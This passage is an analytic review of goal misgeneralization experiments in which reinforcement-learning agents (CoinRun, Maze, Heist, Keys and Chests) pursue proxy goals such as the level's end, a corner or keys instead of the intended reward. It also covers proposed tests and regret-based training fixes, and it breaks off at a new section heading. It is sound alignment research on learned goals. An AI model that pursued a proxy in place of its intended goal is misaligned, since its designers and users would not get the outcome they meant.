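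adamShimi suggested one such alternative in a comment on the 2021 post by jbkjr and Langosco. The agent might have learned to "collect all the keys and then open all the chests". In training, this plan earns the full reward if there is enough time, though it involves some unnecessary walking. In a test level, an agent following it would collect three useless keys and then open every chest. adamShimi asked whether the agent does open all the chests when it isn't stuck trying to reach its inventory, and the paper does not answer.

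The low test return counts against this explanation if the highest possible reward was unchanged and the agent had enough time. The training levels could provide further evidence, since an agent that strictly follows the plan would walk past a nearby chest with a key in hand as long as other keys remained.

The agent may also have learned a habit that suits scarce keys, such as picking up every key it can reach and using each one when a chest is close. This is a good way to pursue the intended goal and becomes wasteful only when there are spare keys, which the agent never had in training. As with adamShimi's plan, an agent with this habit should open the remaining chests once it has run out of keys to collect, whereas an agent that valued keys for themselves would have little reason to open them.

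A later experiment with the original Heist shows how persistent such a habit can be. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, a summary of a master's thesis at the University of Cape Town, describes an agent trained on levels where it had to collect blue, green and red keys in that order to unlock the way to the gem. The researchers then put it in a cross-shaped maze with the three keys and the gem in separate arms. There were no locks, so the agent could have gone straight to the gem, but it took the blue key first 93% of the time.

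A habit of following the order that worked in training better explains why the agent preferred the blue key so strongly, which a general attraction to keys would not explain. The result shows that an agent may keep collecting a key after the reason for collecting it is gone. The Keys and Chests agent may behave differently, because its keys have no required order and its network is larger.

The same study is also relevant to whether unfamiliar numbers of objects confuse the agent. The researchers examined activations, the numbers that units in the network produce as they process an image. Strongly negative activations marked places the agent still had to visit, and they rose toward zero as it collected each object. Adding a constant to all the activations in one layer changed which object the agent took first, and at one setting it took the green key first 94% of the time.

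That network seems to track the agent's progress through a level partly by the overall strength of its activations. If the Keys and Chests agent's network does something similar, a screen with twice as many keys as usual could make it respond as if the level had just begun, when collecting keys is the right thing to do. This is speculative, but it would explain how the agent could competently collect more keys than it needs without generally preferring keys to chests. An agent that was simply unable to handle the new levels would be unlikely to reach every key.

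### Levels that would separate the explanations

An experimenter could test whether unfamiliar counts explain the agent's behavior by adding objects while keeping the training ratio. If the training levels have 3 keys and 6 chests, the new ones could have 6 keys and 12 chests in a maze of the same size. The agent would see more keys than it ever had in training, but each key could still open a chest. If it played these levels well but collected too many keys in a level with 6 keys and 3 chests, the number of keys alone would not explain the difference.

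Any test with spare keys will be partly unfamiliar to the agent. In training, the unopened chests always outnumber the keys it holds, so it has never had enough keys to open them all. The experimenter can reduce the unfamiliarity by training on levels of many sizes, so that the agent has seen each number of keys and each number of chests before, though never in this combination.

Barnett proposed comparing the trained agent with two scripted players, one that collects keys and one that opens chests, each as efficiently as possible. Koch and colleagues do not report such a comparison. The chest-opening script would show the highest score the test levels allow, which would make it possible to interpret the lower return. The key-collecting script would show how many chests a player opens by accident while gathering keys.

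The most direct test would be a small maze with two arms, similar to the cross-shaped one in the Heist study. The agent would start at the junction with one key in its inventory, with the only chest in one arm and a spare key in the other. The experimenter would swap the chest and the spare key from level to level, so that a preference for left or right could not affect the result, and would vary the distance to the key.

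An agent that goes straight to the chest is behaving as the intended goal requires. If it fetches the key first and then goes back to open the chest, that would fit adamShimi's plan or a habit from training. If it fetches the key and then stays away from the chest until time runs out, that would be much better evidence that it values keys for their own sake, provided that it was not trying to reach the icons in the corner.

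## Making the agent choose between colour and shape

When the cheese was always in one corner, the agent could find it by its appearance or its location. Langosco and colleagues designed a second Maze experiment in which location doesn't help. In training, the agent earns reward only for reaching a yellow diagonal line, which appears at a random spot in each new maze. The test mazes instead contain a yellow gem, which matches the training object in colour, and a red diagonal line, which matches it in shape, both at random spots.

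Langosco and colleagues report that the agent went to the gem 89% of the time (*n* = 102) and occasionally got stuck in a corner instead.

The intended goal is harder to define here than in CoinRun, where the relocated object is still a coin and collecting it still earns the reward. In these mazes the training object is missing, and the training reward doesn't determine which of the two substitutes should count. Langosco and colleagues therefore claim only that going to the gem is goal misgeneralization if the designer meant the agent to collect lines and not gems. The same run would be correct if the designer wanted the agent to collect yellow things.

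### When one object blocks the way to the other

Maze has no alternative routes, so when a red line lies on the way to the gem, the agent has to walk over it. We therefore can't tell from the agent touching the line first whether it was heading for the line or the gem. Langosco and colleagues left these runs out of the 89%.

The same problem arises when the gem lies on the route to the red line, because an agent heading for the line reaches the gem first. Langosco and colleagues do not mention excluding these runs, and keeping them would favor the gem. Suppose that in 100 levels the line blocks the way to the gem in 20 and the gem blocks the way to the line in another 20. Excluding only the levels where the line is in the way leaves 80. An agent that picked its target at random would reach the gem first in 50 of those (62.5%), made up of the 20 where the gem is in the way and half of the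 60 unobstructed ones. The one-sided exclusion could therefore inflate the result, but it is unlikely to produce 89% by itself.

About 91 of the 102 runs (89%) ended at the gem, which gives an approximate 95% interval of 82% to 94%. This assumes that 102 is the number of runs after the exclusion. If it is the number before, the interval is wider. Like the margins for the CoinRun capture rates, the interval does not account for differences between training seeds.

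### The objects in the 2021 version

jbkjr and Langosco describe the same experiment with other objects. Their agent trained on a yellow gem and then had to choose between a yellow star and a red gem. It "almost always" went to the star, again following color, but they give no count. The 2022 paper does not explain the change of objects.

In the 2022 version, the gem had the matching colour, so the agent might have gone to it because gems are easier to see than lines. The 2021 version helps rule out this explanation, because there the gem had the matching shape and the agent usually went to the star instead.

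### Objects too small to see

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, first tried to reproduce the line-and-gem result with the original code. They noticed that the agent often could not see the objects. The game draws each level as a 512 × 512 picture and shrinks it to 64 × 64 for the agent. In a sample of 100 random levels, shrinking erased the line in about half and the gem in about 20%. The remaining objects were one to four coloured pixels in size.

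This difference in visibility favors the gem. An agent with no preference would go to whichever object it could see and pick at random if it saw both or neither, so it would head for the gem in 50% + (80% − 50%)/2 = 65% of levels. With the invented figures for blocked routes used above, it would reach the gem first in about 74% of the runs that count. That is still below the interval's lower bound of 82%, so these two biases probably don't account for the whole result.

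However, the small size of the objects raises a more basic doubt, because four pixels leave little room for a shape. The agent may have learned to rely on colour because the training images contained almost no usable information about shape. If so, its behaviour is weak evidence of what it does when both features are clear. Ramanauskas and Şimşek add that an agent trained with a line it often cannot see may also learn a way of searching, such as following the left wall.

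### A simplified maze

Ramanauskas and Şimşek changed the game to remove these differences between the objects.

| Change | Confound it removes |
|---|---|
| New images of the line and the gem in eight pure colors | The original yellow line and yellow gem had slightly different shades, and the red line had a few yellow pixels on it |
| Every maze is 5 × 5 squares, with no padding around it | Objects no longer vanish, because each square is about 13 pixels wide |
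| No dead ends | The agent can always walk around one object to reach the other |
| Either object ends the episode, each with its own reward | The reward shows which object the agent reached first |

The first agent trained in the new maze also preferred the yellow gem to the red line, so this preference can arise without poor visibility or blocked routes.

The smaller maze also shortened a training run to about 40 minutes on a graphics processor, compared with 40 hours for the original game. Ramanauskas and Şimşek could therefore train more than 1,000 agents and test them in more than 10 million episodes. They usually trained 100 agents at a time, changing only the random seed, which sets both the network's starting weights and the training levels. They tested every agent on the same 1,000 new levels.

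### Separate scores for preference and capability

An agent can choose the gem over the line half the time either because it has no preference or because it is wandering about. Ramanauskas and Şimşek distinguish these cases by scoring each agent twice.

The preference score is the share of test runs in which the agent reaches one object before the other. To find the score that a full preference would produce, the researchers tested an agent with a yellow line and an invisible object. It stepped on the invisible object on its way to the line in about 20% of runs. An agent that always aims for the gem should therefore reach the gem first in about 80% of runs, and an agent that always aims for the line should reach the gem first in about 20%. The invisible coin in CoinRun served the same purpose.

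The capability score is the average length of an episode. A trained agent takes about 4 steps to reach an object, while one that moves at random takes about 96. A preference near 50% indicates an agent that competently goes to either object if episodes last about 4 steps, but a capability failure if they last about 96.

The average can mislead when an agent is competent in some levels and stuck in others. An agent that took 4 steps in 60% of levels and reached the 500-step limit in the rest would average about 202 steps, which is worse than random play. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that such cases were rare.

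A short episode doesn't always mean that the agent saw an object. When both objects were invisible, some agents still took only 38 steps on average, so they must have had a better way of searching than moving at random.

### Which color channel the agent uses

Most of the first 100 agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, and several had no preference but were just as capable. When Ramanauskas and Şimşek replaced the red line with a green one, many of the same agents preferred the line, while others still preferred the gem. With a blue line, some agents became less capable.

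If the agents simply preferred colour to shape, replacing red with green should have made no difference, since neither line is yellow. Ramanauskas and Şimşek propose an explanation based on how the network receives colour. Each image is represented as three grids of numbers from 0 to 255, called the red, green and blue channels. There is no yellow channel, so a yellow object has high numbers in the red and green channels and zeros in the blue one.

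| On a black background | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (training) | 255 | 255 | 0 |
| Yellow gem | 255 | 255 | 0 |
| Red line | 255 | 0 | 0 |
| Green line | 0 | 255 | 0 |
| Background | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An agent might find its goal by looking for a diagonal line in the green channel only, which would work perfectly in training. In the test with a red line and a yellow gem, the red line has a green value of 0, the same as the background, so this agent could not see it. The agent would go to the gem, the only object it could see, and an observer would conclude that it prefers colour to shape.

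If the observer replaces the red line with a green one, the result reverses. In the green channel, the green line looks exactly like the yellow line from training, while the gem has the wrong shape. The agent goes to the line, and the observer concludes that it prefers shape to colour. Yet the agent has followed the same rule in both tests, which is to look for a line in the green channel. An agent that looks for a line in the red channel would make the opposite choices.

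"Prefers color" is therefore too broad a description of what the original test measures. The imaginary agent would go to a white line (255, 255, 255) or a cyan one (0, 255, 255) as readily as to something yellow, because both have a green value of 255.

The green line and the yellow gem have the same green value, so an agent that looked only for high green values would have no reason to prefer one over the other. The agents that preferred the green line probably responded to its shape as well.

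### Evidence for the channel explanation

The explanation has to account for the difference between the red and green lines, since an agent should be as likely to learn from one channel as from the other. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suspected that the background textures caused the difference, because their colours are spread unevenly over the three channels and can make a line stand out more in one channel than in another. They trained 100 new agents on plain black backgrounds, and the results for the red and green lines became much more alike, as expected.

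They then had these agents choose between a red line and a green line. The agents split roughly evenly. Many had no strong preference, which suggests that they had learned to use both channels.

An agent that relies on the green channel should choose the green line over the red one. It should also choose the yellow gem over the red line, because it cannot detect the red line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek checked whether the first preference predicts the second across the 100 agents, and found that it accounted for 56% of the variation (*R*² = 0.56). This is good evidence that the channel matters, but they describe the relationship as less robust than they expected.

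One exception is Agent-8894, named after its training seed. It preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem. An agent that used only the green channel could not have preferred the red line to the gem. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that Agent-8894 had learned about both shape and colour, and that shape influenced its choices more.

Another result counts more heavily against a simple version of the explanation. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background, where only the red channel shows the line. A yellow line looks identical to a red one in that channel, so they expected the agents to choose a yellow line over a red gem. About half the agents pursued the gem instead, and the researchers write that they cannot explain this.

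In other tests, the same agents chose between a red line and a green or blue one. Some reached the red line first in more than 80% of runs, more than an agent would if it merely ignored the other line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek think these agents may have avoided the green and blue lines because they mistook them for walls. If so, the green in a yellow line might also have made some agents avoid it. This would mean that an agent can respond to a colour channel in which its goal never appeared during training.

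### Agents that differ only in their training seed

Langosco and colleagues reported that agents trained with different seeds behaved consistently. Results from the simplified maze partly support this, since most of the 100 agents agreed about the red line and the yellow gem, but they disagreed about the green line. Agents that agree on one test may therefore have learned different goals, and may choose differently between another pair of objects.

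These differences are too large to be due to chance in testing. With 1,000 levels, the standard error of a preference score is at most 1.6 percentage points, and all the agents faced the same levels. The differences must have arisen in training, from the starting weights, the training levels or both. Because the seed changed both, the experiment cannot separate their effects.

To look for rarer differences, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line on a black background. White appears in all three channels, so an agent has more ways to detect it. They tested each agent on 11 pairs of objects and found several unusual ones:

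- Agent-56 and Agent-3824 had no preference for the white line over a yellow one, as if they ignored the blue channel.
- Agent-2875 did worse than random play when both lines had a single-channel color (red, green or blue).
- Agent-439 was the only capable agent that strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line.

Of the three cases, only Agent-439 seems to clearly prefer colour over shape. The white gem was exactly the same colour as the training object, while the yellow line had the same shape and matched its colour in two of the three colour channels. If agents generally preferred colour over shape, many of the 512 should have chosen the gem.

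### From the simplified maze back to the original

The agent's choice between objects is much easier to interpret in the simplified maze, because the agent can see both objects and reach either without crossing the other, and its skill is scored separately. Training also takes little compute, so it is practical to train enough agents to see how much they differ, which a test of one or a few agents cannot show.

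The new game differs from the original in other ways, though. An agent that reaches an object in four steps has little chance to show that it can pursue a goal over a long route. In a small maze, agents are also more likely to reach an object by accident, as with the cheese. The agents trained for 10 million steps, a twentieth of the usual number in the original experiments. Ramanauskas and Şimşek acknowledge that the simplified maze may not be varied enough for agents to learn anything that generalizes meaningfully.

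They tested the channel explanation only in this smaller game. It plausibly explains the original result, but the agent may instead have followed colour because the objects in the original images were so small that it could barely make out their shape. To compare the two explanations, an experimenter could train agents on the original range of mazes with larger images, then test them with both red and green lines. If the channel explanation is right, some agents should still change their choice when the line changes colour.

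### Mazes in which shape mattered more

Brown and Young found the opposite in their own 8 × 8 mazes, where agents on average followed shape more than colour. Each square was 16 pixels wide, so the shapes were easier to see than in the original Maze. The training objects were red, blue or black. Red and blue each use a single colour channel and share none, unlike yellow, which shares one with red and one with green.

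The average hides large differences between shapes. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to other red objects, while one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds. Brown and Young also fitted a model to the choices of all 298 agents to estimate how strongly each feature affects what an agent pursues later. The cross scored 8.9, blue 4.8, red 4.5 and the diamond 3.5. Black, which was also the colour of the walls, scored 1.6.

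Each agent was trained from only one seed, so differences between single agents, such as those trained on the red cross and the red diamond, could partly reflect luck in training. The fitted scores are more reliable because they combine many agents, and they also place the diamond below red and blue. It would be incomplete to say that these agents prefer shape, just as it is incomplete to say that the original agent prefers colour.

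## Varying how often training levels separate the goals

An agent trained only on levels with the coin at the right-hand end never encounters a level where running right fails. To find out how much training on such levels would change the agent's goal, several groups kept the test the same and mixed levels with relocated objects into training in increasing amounts.

### A few random coins

Koch and colleagues trained a series of CoinRun agents that differed only in the share of training levels with a randomly placed coin, which was 0, 1, 2, 5 or 10%. They then tested every agent on levels where the coin was always placed randomly. Agents that had seen randomly placed coins more often in training were less likely to miss the coin and run on to the end of the level.

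Most of the improvement came with a small share of random-coin levels. Random coins in just 2% of training cut the rate of missed coins to about a third, as the commenter adamShimi noted from the chart in the post by jbkjr and Langosco. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* makes the stronger claim that 2% "prevents" goal misgeneralization, although in some runs the agent still ended at the wall without collecting the coin. It also says the original researchers tried no smaller share, but the 2021 version of their paper lists 1%.

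This improvement came from a tiny change in training reward. In the replication by Armstrong and colleagues, an agent that had only seen coins at the end still collected 59% of randomly placed coins. If 2% of training levels have randomly placed coins, such an agent misses about 41% of those, or roughly 8 coins in every 1,000 levels. It would lose some of those 8 to deaths whatever its goal, so learning to go for the coin would gain it fewer than 8. Still, if each of the 100,000 training levels keeps its coin in the same place throughout training, 2,000 of them have randomly placed coins, and running right fails in about 800 of those.

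The sweep also helps address some doubts about the original test. An agent might run past a relocated coin because its network can't recognize a coin in unfamiliar surroundings, because it has no memory, or because the coin is out of reach. The agents trained with a few randomly placed coins had the same kind of memoryless network and took the same test, but they missed far fewer coins, so such a network must have been able to get most of the coins the original agent missed. Poor recognition is harder to rule out, because the random coins in training may have taught the network to recognize coins away from the wall as well as to go for them.

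adamShimi also asked whether the random coins were spread through training or came only at the beginning or the end. Koch and colleagues write only that the agents' environments differed in how often the coin was placed randomly, which suggests that the random coins were spread throughout. If they had all come at the end, the experiment would have measured how quickly a finished agent can be retrained, as Armstrong and colleagues did with their ACE agent.

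### Two failures, possibly from different levels

For each agent, the chart has one bar for capability failures and one for runs in which the agent misses the coin and reaches the end. According to the 2021 accounts by Koch and colleagues and by jbkjr and Langosco, both bars show results on the test levels. According to the 2022 paper, the capability failures are from the training levels. Subtracting both bars from 100% gives the share of runs in which the agent collected the coin, but only if the 2021 description is right.

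The 2022 method has an advantage for judging skill. When the coin is at the wall, agents heading for either one have to make the same journey, so their death rates can be compared fairly. On the test levels, an agent heading for the coin can stop halfway, while an agent heading for the wall has to cross the whole level.

Either way, the height of the chart's bar for missed coins depends partly on skill, because a run counts only if the agent survives to the end. Suppose one agent reaches the end without the coin in 30% of test runs and dies in 10%, while another reaches the end without it in 10% and dies in 30%. The second agent seems to have the better goal, but both collect the coin in 60% of runs. Deaths could therefore explain some of the fall in missed coins, since adamShimi noticed that capability failures rose as the share of random coins increased. Readers can check how much they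 could explain only if those failures come from the test levels. If they come from the training levels, the chart leaves out the deaths needed for that check.

The rise in capability failures also means something different on test levels than on training levels. On test levels, an agent that goes for coins may attempt difficult jumps that an agent running right never tries. On training levels, where the coin is nearly always at the wall, a rise would suggest that the agent has become worse at the ordinary game. adamShimi guessed that a few random coins teach the agent that it must do something more complicated than go right, but don't give it enough practice to do it well.

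The missed-coin bars are still comparable with one another because they all use the same kind of test level and the same definition. Only the comparison between a missed-coin bar and the capability bar beside it depends on which description is correct.

### Widening the region around the corner

For Maze, Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region in the top right of the maze during training, and varied the region's size from 1 to 16. At size 1, the cheese is always in the corner, as in the original experiment.

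*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* doesn't define "size", but the word almost certainly means the length of the region's side. Later analysts describe one of the agents as trained with the cheese in the top-right 5 × 5 squares. That region contains 25 squares, so it would be outside the sweep if size meant the number of squares. In the largest maze, which is 25 × 25, a 16 × 16 region covers 41% of the area, while a region of 16 squares would cover less than 3%. A 16 × 16 region also covers the whole of any maze up to 16 squares wide.

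Once the region is larger than one square, the corner is no longer a perfect proxy for the cheese. A mouse that goes to the corner and stays there gets the cheese only if the cheese is in the corner or on the way. But heading for the corner is still a good way to begin, because it usually brings the mouse closer to the cheese. In the largest maze, the bottom left corner is at least 48 moves from the top right corner, while every square of a 5 × 5 region is within eight squares of the top right corner, counting across and down. Walls can make the walk between two nearby squares much longer, so heading for the corner sometimes takes the mouse down the wrong branch.

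An agent could therefore do well in training by combining the two goals, walking toward the upper right and turning to the cheese once it is near. In a test maze, this agent would go to the cheese if it was in the top right region and to the corner if the cheese was far away. The 5 × 5 agent does go to the cheese in some mazes and to the corner in others. A single success rate would hide this pattern, so an experimenter needs to report results separately for cheese inside and outside the training region. The paper gives the results of the sweep only as a graph.

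### Coins in the last fifth of the level

In their replication of CoinRun, Shah and colleagues also varied how far the coin could be from the right-hand end of the level during training. They then tested each agent on several of these ranges of coin positions. Agents trained with the coin in the rightmost 20% of the level could collect coins anywhere in the level.

Their levels place the coin in steps of 10%, so in this training range it can be 80%, 90% or 100% of the way along. About two thirds of the training levels had a relocated coin, but it had moved only a short way. The sweep by Koch and colleagues moved the coin farther, but in only 2% of levels.

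CoinRun's layout helps explain why short moves were enough. The agent starts at the left and has to pass every position on its way to the end, so it can reach a coin anywhere by running right until the coin comes into view and then going to it. It can learn this rule entirely from coins near the wall. The corresponding rule in Maze, heading for the corner until the cheese is near, fails when the cheese is in another part of the maze. Doing well with distant coins therefore requires less of an agent than doing well with distant cheese.

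The replication is fairly solid on the main point. *Goal Misgeneralization* again averages results over ten training seeds and evaluates agents on levels that do not appear in training. For each seed, the researchers checked the agent periodically during training and kept the version with the highest average reward. The 20% figure may not apply to the original agents, because the replication's network had a memory component and theirs did not.

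### What counts as a distinguishing level

A share such as 2% is hard to compare between games, because a random position sometimes leaves the two goals in agreement. Karim Abdel Sadek, Matthew Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues define the relevant levels formally in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. For a policy π, a rule for choosing actions, they write *V*<sub>R</sub>(π, θ) for its expected discounted reward in level θ under goal *R*. Here *R* is the intended goal and *R′* is the proxy.

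- A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for *R′* is also optimal for *R*.
- A level is distinguishing if at least one policy that is optimal for *R′* earns less than the maximum under *R*. If it falls short by more than an amount *C*, the level is *C*-distinguishing.

The definition treats the two goals differently because it is about what an agent can learn from a level. In a non-distinguishing level, an agent that pursues the proxy perfectly also earns the full reward, so training doesn't push it to change. It doesn't matter whether an agent that pursues the intended goal would do badly at the proxy.

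A level is distinguishing if at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy goal does badly on the intended goal, even if other such policies do well. Suppose the proxy rewards reaching a corner, and the cheese is elsewhere. A mouse can go to the corner and stay there, or go to the corner and then on to the cheese. Both policies are optimal for the proxy, but the first never reaches the cheese, so the level is distinguishing.

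If the cheese blocks the only route to the corner and taking it ends the episode, the mouse can never reach the corner. Every policy then earns zero reward under the proxy goal, so all are equally optimal, including one that avoids the cheese. The level therefore counts as distinguishing, although a real agent walking toward the corner would take the cheese on its way, and its behavior wouldn't show which goal it had. If the mouse can't reach the cheese, the level is non-distinguishing because no policy earns any reward under the intended goal.

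### How rare counterexamples can leave the proxy in place

Abdel Sadek and colleagues use the definition to show why a small share of distinguishing levels may not be enough. Let α be that share in training, and scale rewards so that each level's total lies between 0 and 1. An agent that follows the proxy perfectly loses nothing in the non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 in each distinguishing one, so its average loss is at most α. If training can stop at any policy whose average reward is within ε of the best possible, and α is no larger than ε, it could stop at the policy that follows the proxy.

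For example, if distinguishing levels make up 2% of training, an agent whose average reward is within 0.02 of the maximum may still be following the proxy. The theorem shows that the training score can't rule this out, but doesn't predict it. The CoinRun sweep shows that agents can learn to go for the coin even when the possible gain is less than 0.02.

An alternative is to train on the levels where the agent does worst compared with what was possible. The shortfall is called regret:

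*G*<sub>R</sub>(π, θ) = max<sub>π′</sub> *V*<sub>R</sub>(π′, θ) − *V*<sub>R</sub>(π, θ)

An adversary chooses training levels to maximize the agent's regret, and the agent learns to minimize it. An agent that ignores the cheese has high regret in levels where the cheese is away from the corner, so the adversary chooses more of those levels, however rare they were at first.

A second theorem bounds the regret of an agent that can see the whole level. For such an agent, some policy is optimal in every level, so the lowest achievable worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of that minimum has a regret of at most ε in any mixture of levels, including the test mixture. The guarantee depends on whether the adversary can find the distinguishing levels and whether the game gives the correct reward in them.

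Choosing levels with low scores instead of high regret would not work, because an adversary could pick levels that nobody can solve, which have low scores but no regret. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried this, the agents did not become capable in any levels.

### Three rebuilt games

They tested these ideas in new versions of the three maze games. Each has a 13 × 13 grid, and each square not occupied by something else has a 25% chance of becoming a wall. Unlike the mazes in Procgen, these layouts can contain loops, which often let the mouse walk around an object. They can also leave objects unreachable.

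| Game | Non-distinguishing levels | Distinguishing levels | Share needed with random sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Cheese in the top left corner | Cheese at a random spot | About 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Cheese and dish on the same square | Cheese and dish placed independently | About 1% |
| Keys and chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | About 10% |

The labels are approximate. A randomly chosen spot is occasionally the corner, and the mouse sometimes can't reach the cheese. In the last game, even an agent with the intended goal may collect a second key before opening a chest if that saves walking later.

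"Cheese on a dish" adapts the experiment with colors and shapes. The agent earns reward for the cheese, and reaching either the cheese or the dish ends the episode. The network receives a stack of grids, called channels, rather than a colored picture, and ones and zeros in each grid mark where things are. If the cheese and the dish had one channel each, they would be equally easy to learn. The researchers therefore repeated the dish's position in six channels and gave the cheese only one, which makes the dish easier to learn and produces a clearer case of goal misgeneralization. Because of this change, the experiment can't show how often agents would learn such a proxy when nobody has made it easier to learn.

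The new version of Keys and Chests removes two difficulties in interpreting the original. Each level has either 3 keys and 10 chests or 10 keys and 3 chests, so the agent can open at most three chests in both kinds of level, and the episode ends when it has opened three. The inventory also has a separate channel from the keys in the maze, so a key the agent already holds does not look like one it could collect.

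The researchers also calculated the highest possible discounted reward for each level, using a program that tried all 21,600 relevant orders of collecting three keys and opening three chests. The original experiment has no such reference score.

### Random sampling against choosing by regret

Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained agents on mixtures in which distinguishing levels made up between 0.001% and 10% of the total. They also trained agents on no distinguishing levels and on only distinguishing levels. They tested every agent on distinguishing levels. Because some test levels have no solution, the agents trained only on distinguishing levels provide a realistic upper limit on performance.

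In the standard method, the program samples levels at random from the mixture. Agents trained this way misgeneralized in the corner game and in Keys and Chests unless distinguishing levels made up at least about 10% of training. In the dish game, about 1% was enough to prevent this. When the agents did badly, they remained capable on non-distinguishing levels and scored highly on the proxy. In Keys and Chests, the researchers measured the proxy by the average number of keys the agent carried, since carrying more than three suggests it is collecting too many.

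The games, the networks' inputs and the definitions of success differ between the two papers, so the higher figure in the corner game (10%, compared with 2% in CoinRun) doesn't show that the corner is a proxy that is harder to train away. The CoinRun paper reports a large drop in failures at 2%, while the corner-game paper looks for the point where performance stops falling short. The new results do show that a small share of counterexamples is not always enough.

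The regret-based methods keep a store of 4,096 levels and train the agent on those where its estimated regret is highest. One, PLR<sup>⊥</sup>, adds only levels sampled from the mixture. Another, ACCEL, also makes altered copies of stored levels, for example by adding a wall or moving the mouse's starting square. In the main experiments, these alterations could not turn a non-distinguishing level into a distinguishing one.

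Both methods need an estimate of the highest possible reward in each level. A practical estimate is the highest reward the agent has earned in that level so far. The researchers also calculated the exact maximum to see how well the methods could work with a better estimate.

In the corner game, all the regret-based methods prevented goal misgeneralization at a 1% share of distinguishing levels, and some did so at lower shares. ACCEL with the exact maximum worked in all three games at every share above zero, including 0.001%, which gave it very few distinguishing levels to start from. A run of 200 million steps has about 6,100 updates, each using 256 parallel games. If the program samples one new level per game for each update, it draws about 1.6 million levels, of which only about 16 are distinguishing at the 0.001% share. ACCEL can make many variations of each one it finds, whereas random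 sampling shows each one to the agent only once.

Neither method could find distinguishing levels if the mixture contained none. A variant of ACCEL created its own by moving the cheese or changing the numbers of keys and chests. It could do this only because the researchers had given it changes that could separate the goals, and choosing such changes requires some idea of which features might matter.

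With the practical estimate of regret, ACCEL did worse than random sampling in Keys and Chests. Chests are scarce in the distinguishing levels, so an agent that collects too many keys rarely opens every chest, even by luck. The highest reward it has earned there is well below the true maximum, so ACCEL underestimates the agent's regret and trains it on other levels.

The researchers also tested how the cheese's position affected whether an agent found it. They made 122 levels with the same walls and the same starting square for the mouse, changing only the position of the cheese. For each combination of training method and share of distinguishing levels, they tested the first of the eight trained agents. Agents trained with more distinguishing levels or with better methods generally succeeded at more positions, but some had "blind spots", positions where they failed despite doing well elsewhere.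 An agent can therefore have a good average in random test levels even if it pursues the cheese only in certain places.

### Difficulty and reward change with the mixture

Adding relocated objects to training gives the agent evidence against the proxy, but it also changes how hard the levels are and how often the agent earns reward. A relocated coin is usually closer to the start, so an untrained agent is more likely to reach it by chance. Because reaching the coin ends the episode, the same number of training steps then includes more episodes. An agent trained on more varied levels might do better partly because it earned reward more often.

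This matters less when the change to training is small. In the CoinRun sweep, at least 98% of training is the same for the agents with 0% and 2% random coins, so easier levels are unlikely to explain such a large drop in missed coins. In the experiment by Shah and colleagues, coins placed in the rightmost 20% of the level are on average 90% of the way along, so the journey is only a tenth shorter. It would be half as long if the coins were spread over the whole level. The most informative comparisons are therefore those with little variation, where the agent's behavior changes a great deal but the difficulty hardly changes.

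The same applies to the rebuilt corner game. Ignoring walls, a random starting square is on average 12 moves from the corner but only about 8.6 from a random piece of cheese. When 10% of levels are distinguishing, the average distance to the cheese falls by about 3%. Regret-based selection is harder to judge because it changes the difficulty of the levels throughout training, as well as the share that are distinguishing. For example, Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that it quickly removed levels where the mouse could not reach the cheese, while random sampling keeps them. Their results are therefore stronger evidence for regret-based selection as a whole than for the extra distinguishing levels being the only cause of its effect.

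An experimenter could separate the two effects in Maze by matching distances. One group of agents would train with each relocated piece of cheese as many steps from the mouse as the corner is. A second group would train with the cheese always in the corner, but the mouse would start closer to it in some levels. These agents would earn reward more often without seeing any evidence against the proxy. If only the first group learned to go to the cheese rather than the corner, easier reward could not be the reason.

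## Changing one feature while the level stays fixed

Two CoinRun levels with randomly placed coins may also differ in their platforms, enemies and length, so to isolate the effect of the coin's position, the experimenter has to average over many levels and hope that the other differences even out. The experimenter can instead take one level, change a single feature and compare the network's outputs before and after.

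The agents' networks are deterministic, so the same picture always produces the same action probabilities and the same estimate of future reward. Chance enters only when the program samples an action from those probabilities. If two pictures differ only in a piece of cheese, the cheese must cause any difference in the outputs. The experimenter still needs to test many levels to learn how general the effect is.

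### The critic's estimates with and without a coin

Langosco and colleagues studied the critic in CoinRun with a comparison of this kind. They collected 950 images from different stages of levels, some with a coin in view and some without, and averaged the critic's estimates for each group. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. They conclude that the critic had learned to value the end of the level instead of the coin.

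The paper doesn't state whether the images were matched pairs, meaning the same frame with the coin and with the coin erased. They may instead have been frames from many levels, sorted by whether a coin was visible. In that case, the two groups could also differ in hazards or in how far the agent still had to go.

Unmatched images also make small effects harder to detect. If the critic's estimates within a stage have standard deviation σ and each group contains *n* images, the difference between the means of two separate groups has a standard error of σ√(2/*n*). For matched pairs whose estimates have correlation ρ, the standard error is σ√(2(1 − ρ)/*n*). Erasing a coin changes only a small part of the picture, so ρ could easily be 0.95, and an experiment with matched pairs could then detect an effect about 4.5 times smaller.

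In the middle of a level, even a critic that recognized the coin might change its estimate only slightly. *Understanding RL Vision* points out that the critic in effect estimates the discounted probability of completing the level. Because a skilled agent usually completes it, the estimate can be high before any coin appears. In one of the article's examples, the network mistook a yellow-brown background shape next to a wall for a coin, and its estimate rose from 95% to 98% for a single step. That was a different network, but the example shows how little a coin may raise an estimate that is already high.

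The end of the level provides a better test. If the agent is at the wall and the coin is somewhere else, little reward is likely, so a critic that had learned to track the coin should produce a much lower estimate. A drop that large should be visible even in unmatched images, and Langosco and colleagues found none. But in training the wall always had a coin beside it, so the critic never had to learn that the wall alone is worth nothing. Its estimates show which feature it relies on, but not whether the network can detect a coin.

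In 2021, jbkjr and Langosco tracked the critic's estimate through a single run with a relocated coin. They thought it plausible but not certain that the estimate reacted to the coin. The estimate rose far more as the agent approached the wall. This test could not isolate the coin's effect because the whole scene changes during a run.

### A wall the agent can pass through

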